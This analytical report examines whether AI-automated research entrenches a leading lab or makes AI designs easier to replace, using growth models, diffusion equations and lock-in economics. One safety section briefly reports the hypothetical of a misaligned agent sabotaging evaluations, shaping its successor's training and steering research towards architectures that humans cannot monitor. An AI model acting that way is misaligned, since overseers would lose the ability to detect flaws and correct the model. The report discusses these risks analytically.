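# Will AI-automated research widen a leading lab's lead or make AI designs cheaper to replace?

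## The two predictions and the questions they combine

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. A handful of companies, usually called frontier labs, build the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. By February 2026 the American labs had begun to automate large fractions of their own operations, as the policy writer Dean Ball observed in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*.

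Observers disagree about how AI-automated research will affect competition between labs. Some expect the lab with the best automated researchers to pull further ahead, because better models make better researchers, and expect the methods it chose early to become hard to replace. Others expect cheap AI labour to make it easy to retrain models, adopt new architectures and drop old methods, so that designs and leaders both change more often. Each prediction combines a claim about which lab leads with a claim about what labs build. Published arguments for either prediction mostly address only one of its two claims.

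### What a lab's design consists of, and what automation changes

The most basic part of a design is the architecture, the layout of the neural network. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that all models at the time used the Transformer, a layout in which the network weighs each piece of a text against the others. Labs constantly modify it. DeepSeek, for instance, further developed a variant called "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only part of the network.

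The training method builds on the architecture. A model first learns to predict large amounts of internet text (pretraining), and later stages shape what it does with that knowledge. Since 2024 the most important later stage has been reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reasoning its way to answers that a program can check. The data pipeline supplies the training material, which now includes text that models write and grades that models give to other models' answers. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) lists both as standard building blocks. Chip code makes the model's arithmetic run fast on a particular processor. Finally, a lab uses tests and monitors to check what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.

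These layers depend on each other. Engineers tune chip code to the operations of one architecture, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless on a model that does not reason in writing. A lab replacing its incumbent design, the one it has built its other work around, therefore faces a switching cost in labour, compute, testing and delay that goes well beyond the new component.

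AI can automate some of this work sooner than the rest. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training runs) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In one engineering case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, when the job would normally take two or three days. But Anthropic still reports large gaps between Claude and its staff in choosing goals.

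Epoch AI, a research institute, grades the automation of AI R&D from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic placed 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5. These are the company's own ratings, based on its internal records. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) split the process into execution, review and decision-making. They judge that execution is close to fully automated, with AI agents writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and that decision-making is the least automated.

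Anthropic writes that carrying out an experiment now "costs almost nothing in human time, even if it still has costs in compute". Both predictions start from this observation. People who expect a leading lab's lead to compound stress that compute is still scarce, while those who expect redesign to become cheaper stress that labour is no longer the constraint it was.

### The compounding lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, states the first prediction most plainly. It argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, which raise what each chip can achieve. As models take over AI research, a better model also does better research, which strengthens this feedback. A compute advantage thus "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead in AI itself".

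Amodei's essay supplies the arithmetic behind the middle steps. He describes an improvement as a "compute multiplier". A 2x multiplier buys for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. Labs regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x, and they spend the savings on smarter models. His guess for the total in early 2025 was about 4x a year. Multipliers compound, so a modest difference in the rate of discovery grows over time. If a leader gained 5x a year and a follower 4x, the leader's relative advantage in effective compute would grow by a quarter each year and nearly double in three years, even if both bought chips at the same pace.

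Amodei was more cautious about the outcome. He wrote that if China could not obtain millions of chips, there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems.

Both texts compare countries, though, and the argument is weaker when applied to single labs. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to labs when they warn of a race among companies in which an early lead could become permanent, and they cite Anthropic for the idea that an "early advantage" could compound. But Anthropic was describing an advantage in compute, which is a stronger premise than being first. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. No such ratio separates the leading American labs, and Amodei expected several of them to have the millions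 of chips needed. If two labs have similar numbers of chips, only the last step of the argument still applies, the feedback from better models to better research.

Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research argues at that level in an interview for *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the news outlet Transformer. He thinks fewer than a hundred top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, and a company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. He adds that such a company might then keep its newest models private. His argument depends on some restriction of this kind, because followers could otherwise rent the same AI to do their own research. Anthropic describes this happening in its less favourable scenario for 2028, where Chinese labs nearly catch up, partly by using American models for their own R&D. They also train on those models'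 outputs, a practice known as distillation. This spread of a leader's methods and abilities to followers, called diffusion, works against compounding. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months" and thought it could reach 12 to 24 months only if governments closed these channels.

The paper is also advocacy. Anthropic sells frontier models and uses the paper to argue for tighter export controls. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of taking its beliefs about the rivalry on faith. The steps could still be right, but they are a line of reasoning, and Anthropic offers no measurement of the loop as a whole.

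Neither Anthropic nor Amodei claims the second half of the prediction, that the leader's design becomes fixed. The lead they describe consists of design changes that the leader finds faster than its rivals do. The closest thing to a premise for a fixed design is in *When AI builds itself*, where Anthropic says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between is incremental, and that Claude excels at incremental work. One could infer that automated researchers will refine the leader's existing design without changing its foundations, but this holds only as long as AI systems remain better at refining designs than at proposing new ones.

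### Cheaper redesign

Eric Drexler, a technology theorist, makes the other prediction in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*. He argues that even ambitious organisations choose projects they can expect to finish, because talent is scarce, development cycles last months and many attempts fail. Automation relaxes those limits, and "teams that spent months on single architecture variants will test hundreds simultaneously". Drexler's main example is connecting several models through their internal numerical states instead of through text. This requires new architectures, adapters and training methods, which currently take experts months to develop. Once automation cuts that time to days, he argues, a lab has no good reason to keep funding "marginal improvements of approaches with obvious architectural ceilings".

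Drexler offers this as reasoning about incentives and gives no measurements to support it. He also acknowledges an obstacle, which is that organisations resist strategic pivots and people advance their careers through visible progress on established metrics. He takes no position on who will lead, but one of his arguments favours incumbents. He writes that the teams best placed to exploit new possibilities are those already working on them, because they are learning which architectural choices combine well.

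Others who hold this view are easier to find among people building companies than among analysts. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the Japanese lab Sakana AI announced a research group that will use AI to redesign the AI development process, as an alternative to brute-force scaling. The venture fund GV makes a similar case in *Recursive Superintelligence*, about the start-up of that name, which wants AI to improve its own codebase. GV co-led the start-up's $650 million funding round, so it has an obvious stake in the thesis. Ball considers both a fundamental change in the nature of AI and faster progress within the familiar paradigm to be live possibilities, and does not choose between them. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* describes AI that improves its own architecture as "still in its infancy".

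All of this concerns designs. The further claim, that leaders will change more often because designs do, is mostly inferred from the falling cost of software. If code is nearly free, a newcomer can rebuild in weeks what took the leader years. The inference is weakest for expenses other than labour. Each of Drexler's hundreds of variants needs experimental compute, the computing power a lab uses to test ideas as distinct from the final training run, so a lab with few chips gains less from nearly free code than a lab with many. In the Transformer interview, Davidson names limited compute as the strongest objection to runaway progress.

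### Two questions, four combinations

Leader turnover is how often a different lab comes to have the best system. Design turnover is how often labs replace an established architecture, training method or toolchain. Each can be high or low regardless of the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

In the first case, one lab stays in the lead and constantly redesigns its AI. A lab with the most chips could run Drexler's hundreds of variants on them and adopt a winner every few months, so that followers would always be copying the design it had just dropped. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 is a national version of this, with American models one to two years ahead and the lead still growing. Each prediction is half right in this case, because the leader stays ahead by having designs that are easy to replace.

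In the reverse case, the leading lab changes but every lab uses the same architecture. The field was close to this in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the standard in 2023. According to Amodei, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Within months OpenAI led again with a model trained to reason. All of these models were Transformers, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that every frontier model was one.

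The leading lab and the dominant design can also change together. Amodei describes the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a "crossover point". The new stage of reinforcement learning was so young that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could join in. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had roughly matched it by January 2025. This is only a partial example, because DeepSeek did not take the lead and Amodei expected the opportunity to disappear as spending rose. Still, the new method gave followers a chance that further scaling of the old one would not have given them. The episode also shows that design turnover depends on which layer is examined, since the training method changed but the architecture did not.

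In the last combination, one lab keeps its lead and the design of its AI stays the same. That lab might use tens of thousands of agents to refine its existing Transformer, and each refinement would make starting over with a new design look less attractive. This would be lock-in if a better architecture existed and the lab kept the old one because switching would cost more than it gained.

A lab's lead can be measured in two ways. The calendar lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader can do today, and the capability gap is how much better the leader's system is at one moment. When progress speeds up, the capability gap can widen even if the calendar lead stays the same. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. With a steady six-month lead, the leader's system could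 complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's at the old pace, and can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long at the new one.

### Why the answer matters for safety

A lab may discover late that an early choice was bad, such as a training method that teaches models to hide their aims or an architecture that humans cannot monitor. It can correct the mistake only if replacing the design is still affordable and someone has a reason to pay for it. Pistillo and colleagues describe how delay could make replacement harder. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could influence the training of its successor and sabotage the tests meant to catch the flaw, so that each more capable generation inherits it. An agent with authority over research direction could also steer the lab towards the architectures that are hardest to monitor.

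A lab's reason to replace a flawed design depends on the competition. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes labs to release models without prudent precautions, which suggests that a lab with a year's lead could more easily stop and rebuild. But that lab would also have less to fear from a rival with a sounder design, and perhaps no one outside it could make it rebuild. If another lab takes the lead while every lab keeps the same architecture, the new leader may have the same flaw.

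Easy redesign is not safe in itself, because a lab can use the same labour to abandon a sound design as to replace a flawed one. For example, Drexler describes coupling models directly through their internal states, which would replace exchanges in text that people can read. Transformer warns that meaningful human oversight becomes less likely once AI systems communicate in machine-optimised code. A lab that can switch from text to direct coupling in days has very little time to check whether its monitors still work.

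## What growth models imply about a leader's advantage

Economists have started to write equations for the feedback loop in which better AI models improve AI research. They usually start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which new ideas come from research labour and the existing stock of ideas. Most of these equations describe a single developer or AI progress as a whole, so they bear directly on whether progress will accelerate. Only a few published models address whether acceleration would help the leading lab.

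### The feedback loop inside one lab

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds the loop from three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability, so doubling efficiency halves that compute. Capabilities are what the trained model can do, and they depend on efficiency and training compute. Research effort is the work of finding better algorithms. More effort raises efficiency, which raises capabilities, and more capable models add to research effort.

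The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In a lab with a fixed human staff and no help from AI, past discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find. If 1% more efficiency brings 1% more discovery, the elasticity is one and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If the elasticity is below one, growth slows as the easy ideas run out, and if it is above one, growth speeds up by itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below one, so steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson (2025) came to the same conclusion about AI algorithms when no other feedback helps, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

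AI researchers add another route from today's efficiency to tomorrow's discoveries, by way of capabilities. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and separate routes add up. Progress accelerates with no growth in staff or chips when

(discovery's response to efficiency) + (discovery's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency) > 1.

If the direct effect were 0.4, for instance, the effect through AI would have to be more than 0.6. Meeting this condition does not, in principle, require full automation, and a lab that automated all of its research could still see progress slow down because ideas had become too hard to find.

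To put numbers on the loop, the authors combine staff, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort. The condition then becomes a product:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results on many benchmarks. Across existing models, 2.7 times as much training compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. If better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute, which is an assumption, acceleration sustains itself when each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

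There is almost no direct evidence on how much a point adds. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a little over half the strength it would need. The 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and faster engineers speed up only the labour part of research. But it is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the newest models may add more per point than the older ones did.

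The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper's figure of threefold yearly growth in efficiency comes from work published in 2024, but the paper also lists a newer figure of tenfold a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With tenfold growth, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs has the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which the calibration leaves out. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the measured gain in efficiency may come from better data, or from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, the historical figures would be a poor guide to what many more researchers could achieve with the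 same chips.

Acceleration might also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. The loop needs only the narrow ones. These could accelerate while broad ones did not, for example because broad ones need data that no algorithm can replace. A lab could then pull far ahead at optimising code but gain much less in the products it sells.

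Something similar can happen within research. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. The authors expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new architectures. If they are right, the feedback would at first speed up improvements to a lab's existing design more than the search for a replacement.

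### Full automation and scarce compute

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later stage, when AI does all of the research. Its 22 authors, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use a quantity *r*, which is how strongly discovery responds to research labour divided by how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio is the same as the return to research above, except that it counts only labour as an input. The authors also assume that under full automation the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to software quality. The rest of the loop then has a strength of 1, so progress accelerates whenever *r* is greater than 1.

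Their values for *r* come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data on three subfields of AI and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The two parameters average 1.40 and 1.01 across the subfields. The difference, 0.39, determines how fast progress accelerates. Each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

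This calculation depends on *r* staying above 1, and the data do not establish that it starts there. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors, which can miss people in neighbouring fields who contributed. Their data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress they credit to ideas may have needed the extra chips. That would make their estimates of *r* too high for a lab with a fixed supply. Chan and colleagues also list reasons *r* could be higher, chiefly that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining.

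In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the same situation with compute held constant. They put the chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years' progress at about 20%. They write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They conclude more broadly that average progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major paradigm shift.

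The most serious objection to all of these projections is that the supply of compute for experiments could limit what automated researchers achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. A million automated researchers would be very valuable to a lab that can substitute careful thought for experiments, but if every idea needs its own test, most of them will be idle until chips are available.

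Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is closer to the truth by examining how labs' use of labour and compute changed with relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The result depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training by the same factor, so the experiments a lab can run stay the same size relative to the frontier. But researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. The required size of experiments matters as much as *r* for competition between labs. If experiments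 are the constraint, a lab's pace depends mainly on its chips, and having the best automated researchers gives it a much smaller advantage.

### Two labs instead of one

Cunningham and colleagues say that small differences in technical skill between firms could become large differences in capability, but they do not model this effect. The extension to two labs that follows is original to this report.

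Suppose two labs have the same, unchanging staff, chips and research methods, but one started three months earlier. Each lab's speed then depends only on how good its own algorithms and models already are. The follower therefore reaches every stage three months after the leader and moves through it at the same speed. The calendar lead stays at three months, whether the feedback is weak or strong enough to cause an explosion.

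The capability gap equals the leader's last three months of progress, so it still grows as progress speeds up. When efficiency triples each year, three months of progress produces a gap of 3^0.25, or about 1.32-fold. If progress runs ten times faster, the same three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the gap is 3^2.5, or about 15.6-fold. That figure assumes the faster pace has lasted for the whole three months. If progress were still accelerating at the rate Chan and colleagues calculate, the gap would be about 6.5-fold on the day the leader first reached the tenfold pace.

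Either gap could matter a great deal while it lasted. With a 15.6-fold advantage in efficiency, the leader could train a model as good as the follower's best with about a fifteenth of the compute. But the follower would have the same algorithms three months later, so an observer who saw only the widening gap could easily conclude, wrongly, that the follower was dropping out of the race.

Assuming constant inputs is unrealistic and favours the leader. If both labs' stocks of chips grow together, the follower reaches each stage with more chips than the leader had there, so it gets through that stage faster and starts to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so at any given level of capability a lab works twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. Under these assumptions,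 a three-month lead between two otherwise identical labs shrinks to about a month and a half after one year. The strength of the feedback again makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both labs.

### Adding diffusion

Labs also learn from each other, and the follower has more to learn when it is further behind. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's efficiency and the follower's. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the yearly growth rates that the leader and the follower achieve through their own research, and let *s* be the rate at which diffusion closes the gap. The gap then changes at the rate

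*x*′ = (*g*₁ − *g*₂) − *s x*.

The leader's faster research widens the gap by the same amount each month. Diffusion narrows it by an amount proportional to its size. The gap stops changing when the two are equal, at

*x* = (*g*₁ − *g*₂) / *s*.

From then on, both labs improve at the leader's rate, though the follower does so partly by copying. The calendar lead is the time the leader needs to make *x* of progress, which is *x*/*g*₁, or (1 − *g*₂/*g*₁)/*s*.

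If *g*₁ = 1.2, *g*₂ = 1.0 and *s* = 2 per year, the leader's own research multiplies its efficiency by 3.3 each year, and the follower's own research multiplies its efficiency by 2.7. The log gap settles at 0.1, so the leader is about 11% more efficient and one month ahead. The table shows what happens when automation changes these rates.

| Case | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *s* | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
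|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.11-fold | 1 month |
| Research three times as fast in both labs | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.35-fold | 1 month |
| Research three times as fast in the leading lab only | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2 | 3.7-fold | 4.3 months |
| Research in both labs and diffusion three times as fast | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6 | 1.11-fold | 10 days |
| Research three times as fast in the leading lab only, diffusion halved | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 13.5-fold | 8.7 months |

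If automation triples both labs' research rates, the leader is further ahead in capability but still one month ahead in time, because the calendar lead depends on the ratio of the two rates. If AI also triples the speed at which labs can reproduce a rival's methods, the lead drops to ten days. People who expect cheap AI labour to erode leads have this second case in mind, which requires automation to speed up imitation as well as research.

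The lead becomes much longer only when the leader's research speeds up and the follower's does not. Even then, diffusion prevents the calendar lead from settling above 1/*s*, however fast the leader becomes. This limit is six months when *s* is 2.

Fixed growth rates leave out the feedback inside each lab. We can include it by making each lab's growth rate depend on its own efficiency. If the labs are again identical except for their starting dates, the leader is faster only because it is further along. Feedback widens the efficiency gap and diffusion narrows it, both in proportion to the gap's size, so the gap grows if feedback is stronger. With the value of 0.39 from Chan and colleagues and *s* at 2, this happens only once progress is nearly five times as fast as today, taking today's pace as a yearly tripling of efficiency. The calendar lead shrinks throughout, even when the efficiency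 gap grows. Acceleration widens the gap but also shortens the time needed to make a given efficiency gain. For small leads these two effects cancel, and diffusion halves the calendar lead about every four months.

The value of *s* in these examples is an assumption. Nobody has measured it for frontier labs, and it could easily change as labs automate. The model also treats progress as a single number that a follower can copy in any amount. In practice, some methods leak within a week, while others depend on a whole organisation.

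### Published models with more than one developer

Gan models a leading and a following country with a diffusion term of the same form and derives the same resting gap. In his calibration, the follower is six months behind and closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month by diffusion. At constant speed, that rate would limit the calendar lead to a little over nine months. In the model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. That figure follows from parameters Gan chose to match a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed as judgements.

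If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to close a six-month gap, because it has less and less left to copy as it catches up. A leading lab could therefore pause for longer than its lead without losing first place. But this holds only if the follower depends heavily on copying. Gan calculates that a follower with the leader's compute, also six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

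In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences simulates three closed labs with little exchange between them. The labs drift apart, which at first seems to contradict the two-lab result, but the divergence comes from his assumption that feedback is stronger in the leading lab. He measures feedback with a reproduction number, borrowed from epidemiology, which compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, improvements amplify from one generation of models to the next. Burtsev set it at exactly one for the leading lab and lower for the other two, and the labs would not have diverged if he had given them equal values.

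Burtsev also simulates an open ecosystem of three labs. None of them can sustain amplification alone, but improvements pass between them so readily that the network as a whole can. For example, if each improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.8 further improvements at the same lab and 0.3 at the other, neither lab reaches one by itself, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total, so progress amplifies. In Burtsev's runs, the open network takes 2.8 years to go from human-level to far superhuman AI, compared with 6.1 years for the closed labs, even though he gave it 20% less research effort. He describes all of these parameters as illustrative. Still, secrecy could slow a leading lab in a way that the simple diffusion equation leaves out, since the leader may also be learning from the labs behind it. If every lab stopped sharing improvements, the leader could keep its lead, but the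 whole field would move more slowly.

Burtsev's model is also one of the few that allow for a change of design. Progress within a research paradigm gets harder as it approaches a limit, so amplification eventually dies out. A new architecture or training method can raise the limit and start another round of amplification. Within one paradigm, the leader meets the hardest problems first, which gives followers a chance to narrow the capability gap. A lab that found the next paradigm and kept it secret could pull away from its followers. However, the model treats such discoveries as external events, so it cannot show whether automated researchers would make them more common or whether the leader would be the one to find them.

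The clearest disagreement comes from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. It models two competing economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware stock. Because many of the real values are unknown, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. The outcomes fell into two groups. In one, diffusion and slow investment wear down the early lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into overwhelming economic dominance.

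Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Sytsma looks at gaps in productivity and income, which can widen while the calendar lead stays the same or shrinks. His most severe category is a hundredfold gap in income, and two explosively growing economies could be that far apart with only a short delay between them. But in his model, unlike in the two-lab derivation, the leader also earns more from its better AI and spends the money on hardware, and wider use gives it experience that improves the technology. The leader and follower therefore no longer have equal inputs. Sytsma finds that these advantages can produce lasting dominance even when AI does not accelerate its own development, and that a follower has a much better chance of preventing it by acting early.

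It is less clear how far this applies to labs. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. Blocs also finance most of their investment from their own income, whereas Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs rely mainly on outside investors betting on future revenue. A lab in second place can buy as many chips as the leader if investors believe it will catch up. If the capability gap becomes very large, investors may stop believing this and cut off the lab's funding, which could lengthen the leader's lead in calendar time.

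### What a longer lead requires

When two labs benefit equally from stronger feedback, the leader's calendar lead therefore grows only if something else makes the leader faster than the follower at the same stage, or slows the follower's learning.

Unequal compute is the most obvious possible source of a leader's advantage. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab with four times its rival's research compute works twice as fast at the same level of capability. Without diffusion, its lead would keep growing. With the diffusion rate *s* at 2 a year and steady growth, the lead would settle at three months. Even the elevenfold compute advantage over China that Anthropic hopes tighter export controls would secure for America would give a lead of only about four months. For that lead to reach 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's favourable scenario, *s*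 would also have to fall to about 0.7, and for 24 months it would have to fall to about 0.35. These figures depend on the square-root assumption. If experiments are the main constraint and speed rises in direct proportion to compute, the leader would be eleven times as fast, but with *s* at 2 its lead would still settle at about five and a half months.

A follower with far fewer chips may also gain less from copying, even if it learns everything the leader knows. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimate that better pretraining algorithms raise efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this difference might be partly because labs with growing stocks of chips had little reason to develop algorithms for small ones. Automated researchers working under a fixed compute budget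 could find methods that better suit a lab with fewer chips.

Secrecy works by lowering *s*. In the example where only the leader's research speeds up, halving the rate of diffusion doubles the lead from 4.3 to 8.7 months. In the starting case, where the two labs' own research is nearly equal, the same secrecy adds only one month. Secrecy is therefore most valuable to a lab that already has another advantage.

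A leader can gain that advantage by keeping its best model for internal use, as Davidson suggests a leading company might, because the model then raises only *g*₁. But the leader has to stay ahead with the model it withholds, and it gives up the revenue the model would have earned. Cunningham and colleagues treat that revenue as a source of chips in the economic version of their loop, so a lab that withholds its best model for long enough may end up with less of the compute its lead depends on.

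## What economic theory says about lock-in and a leader's incentives

Growth models treat progress as a single quantity, so they cannot explain why a lab would keep one design after a better one appears. Economists have argued about this kind of lock-in since the 1980s, mostly using the examples of typewriters, video recorders and car engines. They have also asked whether an industry's leading firm has more reason than its rivals to develop a replacement for its own product. The classic models predate modern AI. Each result depends on a few assumptions, and automated research makes some of them more realistic and others less so.

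### How a worse technology can win

The best-known model of lock-in is from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more valuable as more people use it.

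Suppose users get a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 7.5 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier user of the one they choose. Six people arrive, three who prefer A and three who prefer B. If the two groups alternate, each technology ends up with three users. If the three who prefer A come first, A is worth 10.5 to the fourth person and B is worth 10, so she chooses A although she would otherwise prefer B, and the last two do the same. If the three who prefer B come first, all six choose B. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the same six people arrive.

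In this example, a technology wins for good once it leads by three users. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general condition that A wins for good once its lead exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*, where *b* and *a* are what B's natural supporters get from B and from A before anyone has adopted either, and *s* is what each earlier user adds. If users keep arriving in random order forever, one technology is certain to reach such a lead eventually, but nobody can know in advance which one.

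Society loses little from lock-in when technologies A and B are equally good, but the loss is larger if they improve at different rates. In *Path Dependence*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1998) reprint a numerical example of Arthur's. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each would be worth 13 after 30 adoptions, but after 100, B would be worth 34 and A only 20. The first user chooses A because it is worth more at the start, and later users do the same, so B never gets the users it needs to improve. Arthur (1983) had already pointed out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that a small subsidy does not help. After 100 adoptions of A, a newcomer would need at least 16 in compensation to try B, and that amount grows as more people adopt A.

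This happens because Arthur's users choose only for themselves. The first person to try B would make it better for everyone who came later, but would get nothing in return. AI research as a whole works partly like this. Every published refinement of the Transformer, and every engineer who learns to work with it, makes the Transformer a better choice for the next lab. A lab that pioneered an alternative would fund work whose lessons its rivals could also use. Automated researchers weaken this effect if they can quickly supply the refinements that an alternative lacks, but strengthen it if they are best at whatever the published literature covers most thoroughly.

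### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), gives the most famous example of lock-in. The inventor of an early typewriter arrived at a layout close to today's QWERTY by trial and error, while trying to stop the type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and some competing machines had no type bars to jam and used more sensible layouts. Then touch typing arrived, in a form adapted to QWERTY. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even as better engineering removed the need for a layout that prevented jams.

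David names three conditions behind this result. Keyboards and typing skills had to match, each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily unlearn what they had practised. He also notes that manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists because changing the keys was becoming cheaper while retraining typists was becoming more expensive.

AI labs may face a similar asymmetry. If automated programmers make code the cheap part of a design, labs will tend to rewrite it to suit the parts that remain expensive, such as the chips they already own. The software could then change constantly while the expensive parts become harder to replace.

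In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis deny that the market settled on an inferior keyboard layout. They report virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself, as a lieutenant commander, had supervised those experiments, and they consider them rigged in his favour. Neil Kay, in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), nevertheless finds strong support for the claim that specific historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's development. Both findings can be true, because a historical accident can select a layout as good as any other.

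Liebowitz and Margolis's theoretical objection matters more for AI. A firm that owned technology B in Arthur's example could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money later, because B eventually creates more value. Users might also choose B from the start if they foresaw a hundred adopters. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an avoidable mistake can last only in the odd case where someone knows B is better, or could find out, yet fails to profit from it, while users know only what each technology is worth to the next adopter.

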